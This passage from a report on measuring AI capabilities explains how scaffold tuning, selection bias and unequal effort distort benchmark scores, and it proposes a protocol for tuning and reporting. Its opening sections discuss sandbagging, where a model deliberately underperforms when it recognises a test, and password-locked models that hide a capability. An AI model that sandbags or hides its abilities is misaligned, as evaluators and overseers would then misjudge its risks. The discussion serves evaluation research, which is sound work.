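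The first bound depends mainly on comparing labour and skill. In Redwood's example, a team of 100 full-time contractors stands in for lone terrorists, who are probably fewer and less skilled. If the team can't get a model to do something dangerous, the terrorists probably can't either. This reasoning depends on the model and the available methods staying the same. A developer that keeps control of the model can repeat the test as scaffolds improve. Once the weights are public, the developer would need a team that could stand in for the whole research community, which Redwood thinks is probably impossible.

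The second bound is harder to establish because a model might sandbag (deliberately do badly on a test). Prompt tuning may not reveal sandbagging if the model recognises the development and held-out tasks as tests. Fine-tuning can remove it, but only if the model also sandbags on the training tasks and the training penalises it for doing so.

Splitting tasks into training and test sets protects against overestimates but can contribute to underestimates. Redwood gives the example of a developer who randomly splits ten dangerous tasks into five for training and five for testing. If the model sandbags only on a task about colluding with other AI systems, and that task is in the test set, training doesn't address the sandbagging. Training on the collusion task itself might remove the sandbagging, but it might also teach the model a skill it didn't have.

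*The Elicitation Game* tests elicitation methods on language models trained to hide a capability unless the prompt contains a password. Because the researchers know the capability is there, they can check whether other methods recover it. They also note that people have found latent abilities in ordinary models, sometimes long after release. Without a known ceiling, an evaluator can't tell whether a model has reached its limit or needs a different approach.

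### Unequal effort distorts comparisons

Suppose two models each solve half of all tasks, and a developer tries 50 scaffolds with one model and a single scaffold with the other. On 100 tasks, selection bias could give the first model a lead of up to about 11 points. Held-out tasks would remove that bias, but the comparison could still be unfair. If one of the 50 scaffolds is actually better, the first model will also score higher on new tasks, and the developer won't know how the second model would have done with the same effort.

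METR acknowledged this problem in its 2024 study. It had focused on improving its GPT-4 agents and mostly reused the same techniques for GPT-3.5 Turbo, which might have done better with its own tuning. METR may therefore have overestimated the gap between the two models.

To measure what specialised scaffolds can add, Kapoor and colleagues ran the same models on two benchmarks with a general scaffold and with one designed for that kind of task. The specialised scaffold did better in 9 of 12 comparisons on CORE-Bench Hard, where agents reproduce the results of research papers, and in 11 of 12 on a small set of software problems. The general scaffold cost less in 20 of the 24 comparisons.

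If each comparison were an independent coin toss, one side would win at least 9 of 12 about 15% of the time, and at least 11 of 12 less than 1% of the time. The software result is therefore much stronger, although the comparisons aren't independent because all the models attempted the same tasks.

Why the specialised scaffolds scored higher is less clear. The CORE-Bench team also wrote the benchmark's specialised scaffold, with prompts aimed at its tasks. Some of those prompts may contain knowledge that helps with any research paper, and others may fit only these tasks. Comparing scores on the same benchmark can't show how much each kind contributed.

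Giving every model the same scaffold can also bias the comparison. On a web-browsing benchmark, Kapoor and colleagues found that Claude models did better with the BrowserUse scaffold, while OpenAI models did better with SeeAct. Using either scaffold for every model would have favoured one company's models.

Unequal effort can also distort trends. If evaluators tune more carefully for each new model without retuning for old ones, progress looks faster than it was. If they keep using a scaffold designed for older models, progress may look slower. METR developed Triframe for o1-preview, an OpenAI model from 2024, so comparing it with newer scaffolds is useful even when the comparison finds no difference.

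### ARC Prize's rules for scaffolds

ARC Prize, the foundation behind ARC-AGI-3, tries to limit these problems by hiding most of the games and restricting scaffolds. According to Push to Talk's *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI*, only 25 of the benchmark's 135 games are public. The foundation tests commercial models on a semi-private set. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a technical report on the 2025 contest, says the foundation reports the best scores only on semi-private and private tasks, to reduce the risk of overfitting and contamination.

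The benchmark's launch paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), excludes scaffolds designed for these games from the official leaderboard. At launch, the official prompt told the model little more than that it was playing a game and should win. Specialised scaffolds can go on a separate community leaderboard. The foundation doesn't verify those scores by default and warns against treating them as evidence of progress towards general intelligence. It also runs a competition in which entrants build their own agents, and offers $700,000 for the first eligible agent to score 100%.

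The foundation expects the best general ideas from scaffolds to end up inside the models. For instance, step-by-step reasoning began as a way to prompt GPT-3, and OpenAI later built it into its o1 model. The boundary between a model and its scaffold therefore moves over time, and a rule that allows only plain scaffolds still admits any technique a company has put behind its own interface.

By September 2026, ARC Prize was reporting two kinds of official score. Its Standard scaffold lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's own reasoning between requests and uses compaction. OpenAI had recommended both features. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these results for the semi-private games, with costs rounded to the nearest thousand dollars.

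| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |

The adapter raised the score by 36 to 60 points at lower cost, so extra spending can't explain the gain. Overfitting to the games is also unlikely to explain it, because they were hidden. The main comparison, 62.7% against 99.9%, uses the best effort level for each scaffold, but that choice hardly matters because the adapter's scores across effort levels are all within 1.5 points of one another.

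The measured benefit of reasoning effort also depends on the scaffold. Going from medium to maximum effort added 24 points with the Standard scaffold and almost nothing with the adapter, where there was no room left to improve.

Mixing the two kinds of score would distort the trend. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.78% on the semi-private games with the official scaffold. Compared with that score, GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% looks like a gain of 92 points in two months. If the official scaffold stayed the same over the summer, the new model accounts for about 55 of those points and the adapter for the other 37.

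### Perfect scores on the public games

Custom scaffolds have done very well on the 25 public games. *VISTA* (Han, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a scaffold that shows the model images of the game and stores every frame so the model can go back and zoom in on any of them. With this scaffold, Claude Opus 5 scored 100.00 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 99.00, compared with official scores of 40.68 and 13.33 on the same games. Opus 5 finished all 25 games in 57% fewer actions than first-time human players.

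Han and colleagues added the parts of the scaffold one at a time with GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Scaffold | Score on the public games |
|---|---|
| Official scaffold, with each screen as a grid of numbers | 13.33 |
| Images instead of numbers | 47.32 |
| Higher limits on actions and time | 51.66 |
| One continuous conversation, with compaction | 65.82 |
| Two files for the model's notes, with advice on using them | 70.05 |
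| Stored frames that the model can inspect | 94.10 |
| Exact colour values for selected pixels | 99.00 |

The gain from each step depends on the order of the steps. Images added 34 points at the start, but when Han and colleagues put the grids of numbers back into the finished scaffold, it did about as well as before. The table therefore doesn't show how much each part contributes on its own.

Han and colleagues report no score on the private games, which they say would be a stronger test. Both models came out after the public games did, so the researchers say they can't rule out that those games were in the training data. They also tested design choices such as image size and memory length on the same 25 games, which could have introduced some selection bias.

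Other results suggest that VISTA does not rely only on tricks specific to these games. It uses the same short prompt for every game, and it still scored 84.12 when Han and colleagues redrew the games in 3D. A scaffold that relied on the exact appearance of the screen would fail on the redrawn games, though a model that had memorised the rules could still use them. With little adaptation, VISTA also beat simpler scaffolds on three other visual benchmarks. On 39 visual tracking puzzles, for example, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 41.0% to 63.2%.

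Several other teams have reported nearly perfect public scores, which are hard to interpret without knowing their methods. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues first ran Claude Opus 4.8 on every game. They then used a stronger model, Fable 5, to rerun any game that scored below 80, and kept the higher score. Keeping the better of two runs raises the average even if the second model is no better. If scores on a game vary between runs with a standard deviation of 10 points, this selection adds about 5.6 points to a typical game. The final score of 98.98 also comes from two models, so it isn't an estimate of either one's capability.

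The choice of baseline affects how large a gain appears. NVIDIA (2026) announced that its agent system had raised Opus 5 from a 30% baseline to 100%. Han and colleagues give the same model an official score of 40.68 on the public games. The 30% baseline may come from different games or settings, in which case part of the 70-point gain isn't due to the agent system.

When games are public, one model can also pass solutions to another. Bedi (2026), in *100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set*, reports that Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 96.42 after reading manuals that GPT-5.6 had written. This usefully demonstrates that agents can learn from one another, but it provides little evidence of how well Gemini would work out an unfamiliar game. A scaffold that included such manuals would have the same advantage, and its developer might regard them as ordinary notes.

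The competition provides some evidence on custom scaffolds and hidden games. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a coding agent that Frieder built around an open model. The agent ran on a single graphics card for nine hours without internet access and scored 75.56 on the public leaderboard. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning entry, from Tufa Labs, finished with 72.56%.

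These scores are about 25 points below VISTA's, but the models, computing power and games all differed, so the gap doesn't measure overfitting. Even with the official scaffold, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.33% on the public games and 7.78% on the semi-private ones, so the two sets may differ in difficulty. To find out how much of VISTA's gain depends on the public games, someone would have to run the same model on the hidden games with VISTA and with the official scaffold, and compare the gain there with the gain on the public games.

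## A protocol for tuning and reporting

An evaluator can test a tuned scaffold by running the same model with and without it on tasks not used for tuning. Most of the work comes before that test. Suppose an evaluator has 200 software-repair tasks, ten from each of 20 projects, and wants to know how much a tuned scaffold improves a model's score.

### Step 1: decide what to estimate

Before starting, the evaluator should write down whether the final number will estimate the score on these 200 tasks, one variant's score on the whole population of tasks, the gain from tuning, or the most the model could do. The choice determines which tasks to hold out and how to calculate the uncertainty.

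NIST shows that the error bars depend on whether the estimate is of accuracy on the benchmark's own questions or on the wider population of questions. The usual standard error, the standard deviation of the results divided by √n, is valid for the wider population. It gives intervals that are too wide for the benchmark's own questions, because it includes uncertainty about which questions the benchmark happened to contain. Running each question several times can make either estimate more precise.

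In the example, the evaluator wants the gain in population score on repair tasks from projects that nobody used for tuning.

### Step 2: split the tasks by family or source

Before anyone reads a task or runs a model, the evaluator assigns six projects (60 tasks) to development, four (40 tasks) to validation and ten (100 tasks) to the held-out set. Tasks from one project share code, tests and oddities, so a hint learned from one task may help with the project's other nine. If the evaluator split individual tasks at random, some of that help would be mistaken for general improvement.

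Splitting by project leaves fewer projects to learn from, and an unlucky choice of ten held-out projects can shift the result. A colleague can keep the held-out tasks so the person tuning the scaffold can't look at them.

As a rule of thumb, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science suggests two to five tasks for exploration, 70–80% for tuning and 20–30% for the final evaluation. That would leave 40 to 60 held-out tasks here. The standard error of the gain would be about 40% larger with 50 held-out tasks than with 100. The Network says that the absolute number of tasks usually matters more than the percentages.

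The held-out tasks should suit the breadth of the claim. *AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four levels of generality and argues that a broader claim needs a held-out set that differs more from the tasks used for tuning. The paper also reviews 17 agent benchmarks and counts how many had a suitable held-out set or a plan for one.

| What the claim covers | What to hold out | Benchmarks with a suitable set |
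|---|---|---|
| One kind of task under fixed conditions | New examples from the same source | 1 of 1 |
| One kind of task as conditions change | Examples from changed conditions | 3 of 6 |
| Any task in one domain, such as web browsing | Whole kinds of task | 1 of 8 |
| Tasks in any domain | Whole domains | 0 of 2 |

Seven of the 17 had no held-out set and no stated plan to add one.

Kapoor and colleagues' main case is STeP, an agent that led the leaderboard of WebArena, a set of 812 tasks on copies of six websites. It scored 35.8%, more than 10 points above the next agent. STeP contained fixed procedures for particular WebArena tasks. To open a user's profile on the Reddit copy, for example, it added "/user/" and the user's name to the site's address. New tasks on the same copy would not reveal that this procedure breaks if the site's addresses change. Kapoor and colleagues accept that the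 design was sensible for STeP's purpose, which was to combine procedures for tasks known in advance. The score misleads only someone who wants an agent for other websites.

In the running example, testing on new projects supports a claim about repairing software in unfamiliar projects. To claim that the scaffold helps with software engineering in general, the evaluator would also have to hold out whole kinds of task, such as writing tests or upgrading a library.

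Kapoor and colleagues published the final version of the paper in a journal in 2025, and some later studies have used the kind of held-out sets it recommends. AutoSaddler's developers tested it on new software projects and other people's phones. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) compares agents on whole benchmarks other than the one used to select them. This is the strictest kind of test, and it need not be expensive. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) reports a median cost of about $800 for running one agent on eight common benchmarks. But held-out testing is far from universal. Hu and Tang cite a 2026 audit of 41 papers on self-improving agents, which found that researchers commonly omitted controls needed for valid results.

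### Step 3: fix the budgets and the scoring

Next, the evaluator sets the token limit, the number of attempts, the answer parser and the rules for crashed runs, and applies the same settings to both scaffolds. A short pilot on development tasks shows whether the limits are too tight. The evaluator can then preregister all these choices.

Runs can have several limits, so the plan should name the main one. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, the main limit is cost on three benchmarks and the number of steps on two others. If a run reaches another limit first, such as the 12-hour limit on one benchmark, the researchers score the best solution found so far.

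Without a budget, a developer can raise the score by running the model more often. Kapoor and colleagues compared three elaborate coding agents with simple baselines on 164 short programming problems. One baseline reran the model up to five times if its program failed the example tests, gradually increasing the randomness of its answers. It was about as accurate as the best elaborate agent, and one of the three agents cost more than 50 times as much. If a tuned scaffold uses much more compute per task than the original, the evaluator should add a baseline that uses as much compute as the tuned scaffold.

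The two scaffolds also need the same test conditions. WebArena's copy of Reddit limits how often an agent can post, so tasks that involve posting are more likely to fail if they run one after another. Two equally good scaffolds could therefore get different scores if they run the tasks in different orders.

### Step 4: log every scored variant

The evaluator logs every variant, including those later dropped, and records what changed, why, and the result on each task the variant ran on. Estimating the selection bias requires both the number of variants and their results on individual tasks.

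A program can save all this automatically, so the main difficulty is making sure every run goes through it. The Network also recommends recording the model version, the provider, the exact version of the code, and whether each run was for debugging, development or the final test. The provider matters because providers can serve the same model with different context limits or numerical precision, which can change its score.

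Hand-tuning is harder to record. In *Prompt Fiddling Considered Harmful*, Silver asks how to write an honest report when the method was "I varied the words until it worked", and says he has no answer. A log at least shows how many rewordings were scored, though it omits ideas the person rejected without a run.

### Step 5: choose on the validation tasks

The evaluator may read everything about the development tasks but should see only overall scores for the validation tasks. Suppose the evaluator compares 12 variants, including the untuned scaffold. The highest-scoring variant solves 28 of the 40 validation tasks (70%), and the untuned scaffold solves 22 (55%).

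The 15-point lead includes selection bias, so the evaluator shouldn't report it as the result. With 40 tasks, each score has a standard error of more than 7 points, so the evaluator can't reliably distinguish variants that are a task or two apart and might as well take the simplest of them. Including the untuned scaffold among the candidates lets the evaluator choose it if tuning has made performance worse.

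If each new edit depends on the last validation score, the validation set gradually becomes another development set. The Ladder and reusable holdout methods would limit this, but their guarantees help little with 40 tasks. It is simpler to decide in advance how many times to check the validation scores.

This step takes 480 attempts, and running the same variants on the development tasks takes another 720. Kapoor and colleagues mention a limit of $4 per task for one coding agent. With that limit, all 1,200 attempts would cost at most $4,800.

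### Step 6: run the winner and the baseline once

The evaluator now freezes the winning scaffold and runs both it and the untuned scaffold on the 100 held-out tasks. This adds 200 attempts, which cost up to $800 at the same price per attempt. "Once" means one planned test, which may include several runs per task if they are part of the plan.

The evaluator has to run the baseline on the held-out tasks too, because they may be easier or harder than the tasks used for tuning. The report should also state exactly what the baseline was, because a weak one makes any optimiser look better. With 16 validation tasks, GEPA raised the held-out score on TREC by 18.5 points when it started from a one-sentence instruction, but by only 1.6 points when Hu and Tang restarted it from its own best prompt.

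If the test reveals a broken tool or a faulty scorer, the evaluator can fix it, rerun or rescore both scaffolds, and report the fix. But if the evaluator edits the scaffold in response to the results, they will need new tasks to get another unbiased estimate.

### Step 7: report both scores, the gain and its uncertainty

Suppose the held-out results are as follows.

| | Untuned scaffold solves it | Untuned scaffold fails |
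|---|---|---|
| Tuned scaffold solves it | 42 tasks | 20 tasks |
| Tuned scaffold fails | 14 tasks | 24 tasks |

The tuned scaffold solves 62% of tasks and the untuned one 56%, a gain of 6 points. To find the standard error, we score each task +1 if only the tuned scaffold solves it, −1 if only the untuned one does, and 0 otherwise. The scores average (20 − 14)/100 = 0.06 and their squares average (20 + 14)/100 = 0.34, so the variance is 0.34 − 0.06² = 0.3364. The standard deviation is 0.58, and dividing by √100 gives a standard error of 0.058, or 5.8 points.

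The 95% interval is 6 ± 1.96 × 5.8, or about −5 to +17 points. The standard error would be 6.9 points if the two scores came from separate sets of tasks, so running both scaffolds on the same tasks makes the comparison more precise.

These results are compatible with anything from a slightly harmful scaffold to a very useful one. If the two scaffolds were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 20 to 14 would occur about 39% of the time. The results therefore don't justify reporting either that tuning worked or that it had no effect. The evaluator would need about 730 held-out tasks for an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 6 points.

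More runs per task would help less. If rerunning a scaffold changes the result on 15% of tasks, as in the earlier estimate for Terminal-Bench, running both scaffolds a second time would reduce the standard error from 5.8 to about 5.1 points. Even unlimited runs would leave it at about 4.3, because the evaluator still has only 100 tasks.

The calculation also treats the tasks as independent, although ten come from each project. If the gains on two tasks from the same project have a correlation of 0.1, the variance is 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9 times as large. The standard error rises to 8 points and the interval runs from about −10 to +22. The evaluator can calculate the standard error from the results by averaging the gain within each project and measuring how much the ten project averages vary.

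The winning variant scored 70% on the validation tasks and 62% on the held-out tasks, a gap of 8 points. Choosing the variant with the highest validation score could explain the whole gap. If 12 equally good variants each solve 62% of tasks and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the best validation score would be about 9 points too high on average. The held-out tasks may also be harder than the validation tasks.

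A report could state the main result in one sentence: "After a search over 12 variants, the tuned scaffold solved 62 of 100 held-out tasks and the untuned one 56, a gain of 6 points with a 95% interval of −5 to +17." Researchers rarely report such intervals for agents because repeated runs are expensive. When Kapoor and colleagues tried to reproduce published agent results, many of the original scores were higher than the best of their five runs.

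### Small benchmarks: nested cross-validation

If the benchmark had 60 tasks instead of 200, holding out half would leave 30 for the final score. If the scaffolds disagreed at the same rate, the standard error of the gain would be about 11 points. Nested cross-validation lets every task contribute to the final score.

1. Divide the tasks into five groups, keeping each family together.
2. Set one group aside. Starting from the untuned scaffold, carry out the whole tuning procedure on the other four groups, including the choice of a winner on validation tasks taken from those groups.
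3. Score the winner and the untuned scaffold on the group set aside.
4. Start again from the untuned scaffold for each of the other groups.
5. Combine the results, so that each task's score comes from a scaffold built without it.
6. Run the procedure once more on all the tasks to get the scaffold to use.

The standard error falls from about 11 to 7.5 points. The true uncertainty is somewhat larger because the five searches share most of their tasks. The procedure takes six searches instead of one, so it is practical only for automatic tuning with a modest budget.

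The combined score estimates how well the tuning procedure works on average, not how good the final scaffold is. If the separate results show that one search gained 20 points and another lost 5, the outcome depends heavily on luck, which a single search would not show.

A common mistake is to tune a scaffold on all 60 tasks and then split the tasks into groups to score it. By then, every group has influenced the scaffold. Cawley and Talbot warned against the same mistake with classifiers and argued that researchers should repeat the whole selection process for each split of the data.

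For the same reason, nested cross-validation fails if a person has read all the tasks. Someone who remembers that a task needs an unusual library can't forget it when that task's group is set aside. An automatic optimiser can start afresh only if the evaluator deletes its notes and earlier transcripts. Even then, its training data may have included a popular benchmark, as Opus 4.8's probably included ALFWorld. If all the groups share a shortcut, such as LiveMath's recurring answer option, every search can exploit it and the combined score will still look good.

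### Bootstrap correction for selection

If the evaluator has already run many variants on the same tasks, the log may be enough to correct the winning variant's score. A bootstrap correction uses a table with one row per variant and one column per task.

1. Draw as many tasks as the benchmark has, at random and with repeats allowed. On average, about 37% of the tasks never come up.
2. Find the variant with the best score on the drawn tasks.
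3. Record that variant's score on the tasks that did not come up.
4. Repeat this a thousand times and average the recorded scores.

In the earlier example of 50 independent variants, each with a true solve rate of 50%, the best score on 100 tasks averages 61%. The bootstrap estimate averages 50%, because it scores each winner only on tasks that were not used to choose it. The estimate requires no new model runs. When the variants differ in quality, it tends to be slightly low, because each choice uses only about 63 different tasks instead of 100.

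The bootstrap correction accounts only for the choice among the variants in the table. Suppose a developer reads ten failures and adds a hint for each, which raises a scaffold's score from 60% to 70% without helping on any other task. The hinted scaffold solves those ten tasks whether or not they are drawn, so the bootstrap estimate is also 70%. The correction also fails if the developer deleted the results of unsuccessful variants. If the tasks come from a few projects, the evaluator should draw whole projects rather than individual tasks.

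Hu and Tang describe a more formal method, SIREN, which uses held-out splits to estimate the performance of a search that reuses benchmark tasks. Its guarantees assume a fixed shortlist of candidates and a sufficiently stable choice among them. A developer who keeps inventing new edits after looking at failures violates the first assumption.

### Freshly written tasks

If someone has read every task, no split of the old tasks can provide an unseen test set, so the evaluator needs new ones. Someone who hasn't seen the tuned scaffold should write them to the original specification. If the benchmark draws its tasks from a growing source, as SWE-rebench does, the evaluator can instead freeze the scaffold and wait for the next release.

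The new tasks may be harder than the old ones, so both the tuned and untuned scaffolds have to run on them. Suppose the untuned scaffold scores 56% on the old tasks and 50% on the new ones, while the tuned scaffold scores 70% and 58%. The tuned score falls by 12 points, but the untuned score also falls by 6. The gain from tuning therefore shrinks from 14 points to 8, and the 6-point difference is the best estimate of how much of the original gain came from fitting the old tasks.

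Writing agent tasks takes time, since each needs a working environment and a reliable scorer, but a small batch gives only a rough estimate of the gain. With 20 new tasks and the same rate of disagreement as before, the standard error is 13 points. New tasks that copy the old ones too closely are also a poor check, because they may contain the same shortcuts. If the task writers keep only tasks that the untuned scaffold fails, its score will be too low and the measured gain too high.

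### Equal tuning for every model

To compare models, an evaluator can give them all the same scaffold or the same amount of tuning. The first approach shows how the models do under one set of conditions, which may suit some of them better than others. For example, the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's team announced on its news page, *Insights*, in December 2025 that Claude Opus 4.5 had solved CORE-Bench with the Claude Code scaffold. The team had published its own results for the same model the week before, and revised its view after another researcher told it about an updated scaffold.

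To tune models equally, the evaluator gives each one the same starting scaffold, development tasks, feedback, number of variants and stopping rule. The evaluator then chooses each model's best variant on validation tasks and tests the selected variants on the same held-out tasks. In the running example, each additional model adds 1,400 attempts. The Network distinguishes scoring, which should always be the same for every model, from prompts and settings, which may differ if the aim is to find out what each model can do.

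Equal tuning budgets can still favor one model. If the budget is in dollars, a more expensive model gets fewer prompt or scaffold variants. If the same person tunes two models in turn, the second benefits from what that person learned on the first. Running every model with each winning scaffold would show how much of a model's lead comes from a scaffold that suits only that model.

In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) prepared models equally by fine-tuning their weights instead of tuning their scaffolds. They fine-tuned 61 models separately for each of 24 benchmarks. For each model and benchmark, they tried three learning rates (how much each batch of examples changes the weights), chose the version that did best on validation questions, and scored it on the test set.

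Kendall's τ is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The average τ between two benchmarks' rankings of the models rose from 0.52 without the extra training to 0.76 with it. Without ties, that means two benchmarks put a given pair of models in the same order 88% of the time instead of 76%. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks.

This suggests that unequal preparation causes much of the disagreement between benchmarks, though agreement alone doesn't prove that the new rankings are right. Zhang and colleagues also found that, for models without instruction training, skill at predicting ordinary text before the extra training is a good guide to the score afterwards. The training itself is therefore less likely to have created the agreement.

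The method needs access to the weights and a supply of training examples. Zhang and colleagues considered only models of up to 14 billion parameters and benchmarks with at least 1,000 training examples. Few agent benchmarks have that many tasks. The study also left out six benchmarks because of problems with the fine-tuning, such as more than a fifth of the models failing to improve. The method measures a model's potential after training, so someone who plans to use a model without further training should test it without fine-tuning.

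### Reporting over paraphrased prompts

To follow the suggestion of Silver's colleague, the evaluator can write ten paraphrases of the winning prompt before the final test and check that each keeps all the instructions. The evaluator can then report the average and spread of the paraphrases' scores beside the original prompt's score.

If the original prompt scores 62% on held-out tasks and its paraphrases average 57%, the 62% is still a fair estimate for that exact prompt, because the held-out tasks played no part in choosing it. The 57% estimates what a user could expect from similar instructions in different words.

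Running all ten paraphrases on 100 tasks would take 1,000 attempts. The evaluator can instead give each task one paraphrase at random, which takes 100 attempts and still gives a fair estimate of the average, but a poor estimate of the spread across paraphrases. Paraphrasing can't test the scaffold's code or tools. It also can't reveal that the prompt contains the answer to a task, because a faithful paraphrase will contain it too.

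### Official guidance in 2026

NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft, AI 800-2, in January 2026 and invited comments until the end of March. The draft is voluntary and covers choosing benchmarks, running evaluations, and analysing and reporting the results. In a separate report, AI 800-3, NIST covers the choice of accuracy in step 1 and asks evaluators to state the assumptions of their statistical method.

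The Network's guidance of July 2026 builds on the NIST draft and is more specific about tuning. Besides the split and log already described, it calls for uncertainty estimates and describes preregistration as best practice. It covers automated tests of models and refers evaluators to other documents for the additional problems of testing agents, including scaffold design. An evaluator who tunes scaffolds can follow most of it, but has to decide how to split the tasks by project or website.

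Companies can voluntarily follow the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. According to the Network, Appendix 3 of the code's safety and security chapter requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Tuning on the test tasks threatens internal validity, because the score may reflect the tuning instead of the model. Held-out tasks from new sources provide evidence of external validity, and a full log helps others reproduce the result. The three terms do not specify how many tasks to use or how to split them.

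NIST is also developing tests that outsiders can't tune on directly. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reported in July 2026 that NIST had launched a programme that will grade models on data exclusive to the programme. NIST wants it to eventually include hundreds of tasks, data sets and subject areas. As with other private benchmarks, developers could still tune to the scores. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes another draft, which offers organisations a four-stage method for designing their own tests.

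### A reporting checklist

A report on a tuned scaffold should give:

- the quantity that the score estimates, and the range of tasks the claim covers
- the model version, provider and settings, and the exact version of the scaffold
- the number of development, validation and held-out tasks, the rule for splitting them, and who had read which tasks
- the budget per task, the scoring rules, and the treatment of crashes and exclusions
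- the number of variants scored, including those dropped, and the total cost of the search
- the winner's validation score and its held-out score
- a description of the untuned baseline, its held-out score, and a compute-matched baseline if the budgets differ
- the held-out gain with its 95% interval, and the number of tasks that only one of the two scaffolds solved
- the amount of tuning each model received, if the report compares models
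- any earlier use of the held-out tasks, and any change made after seeing their results.
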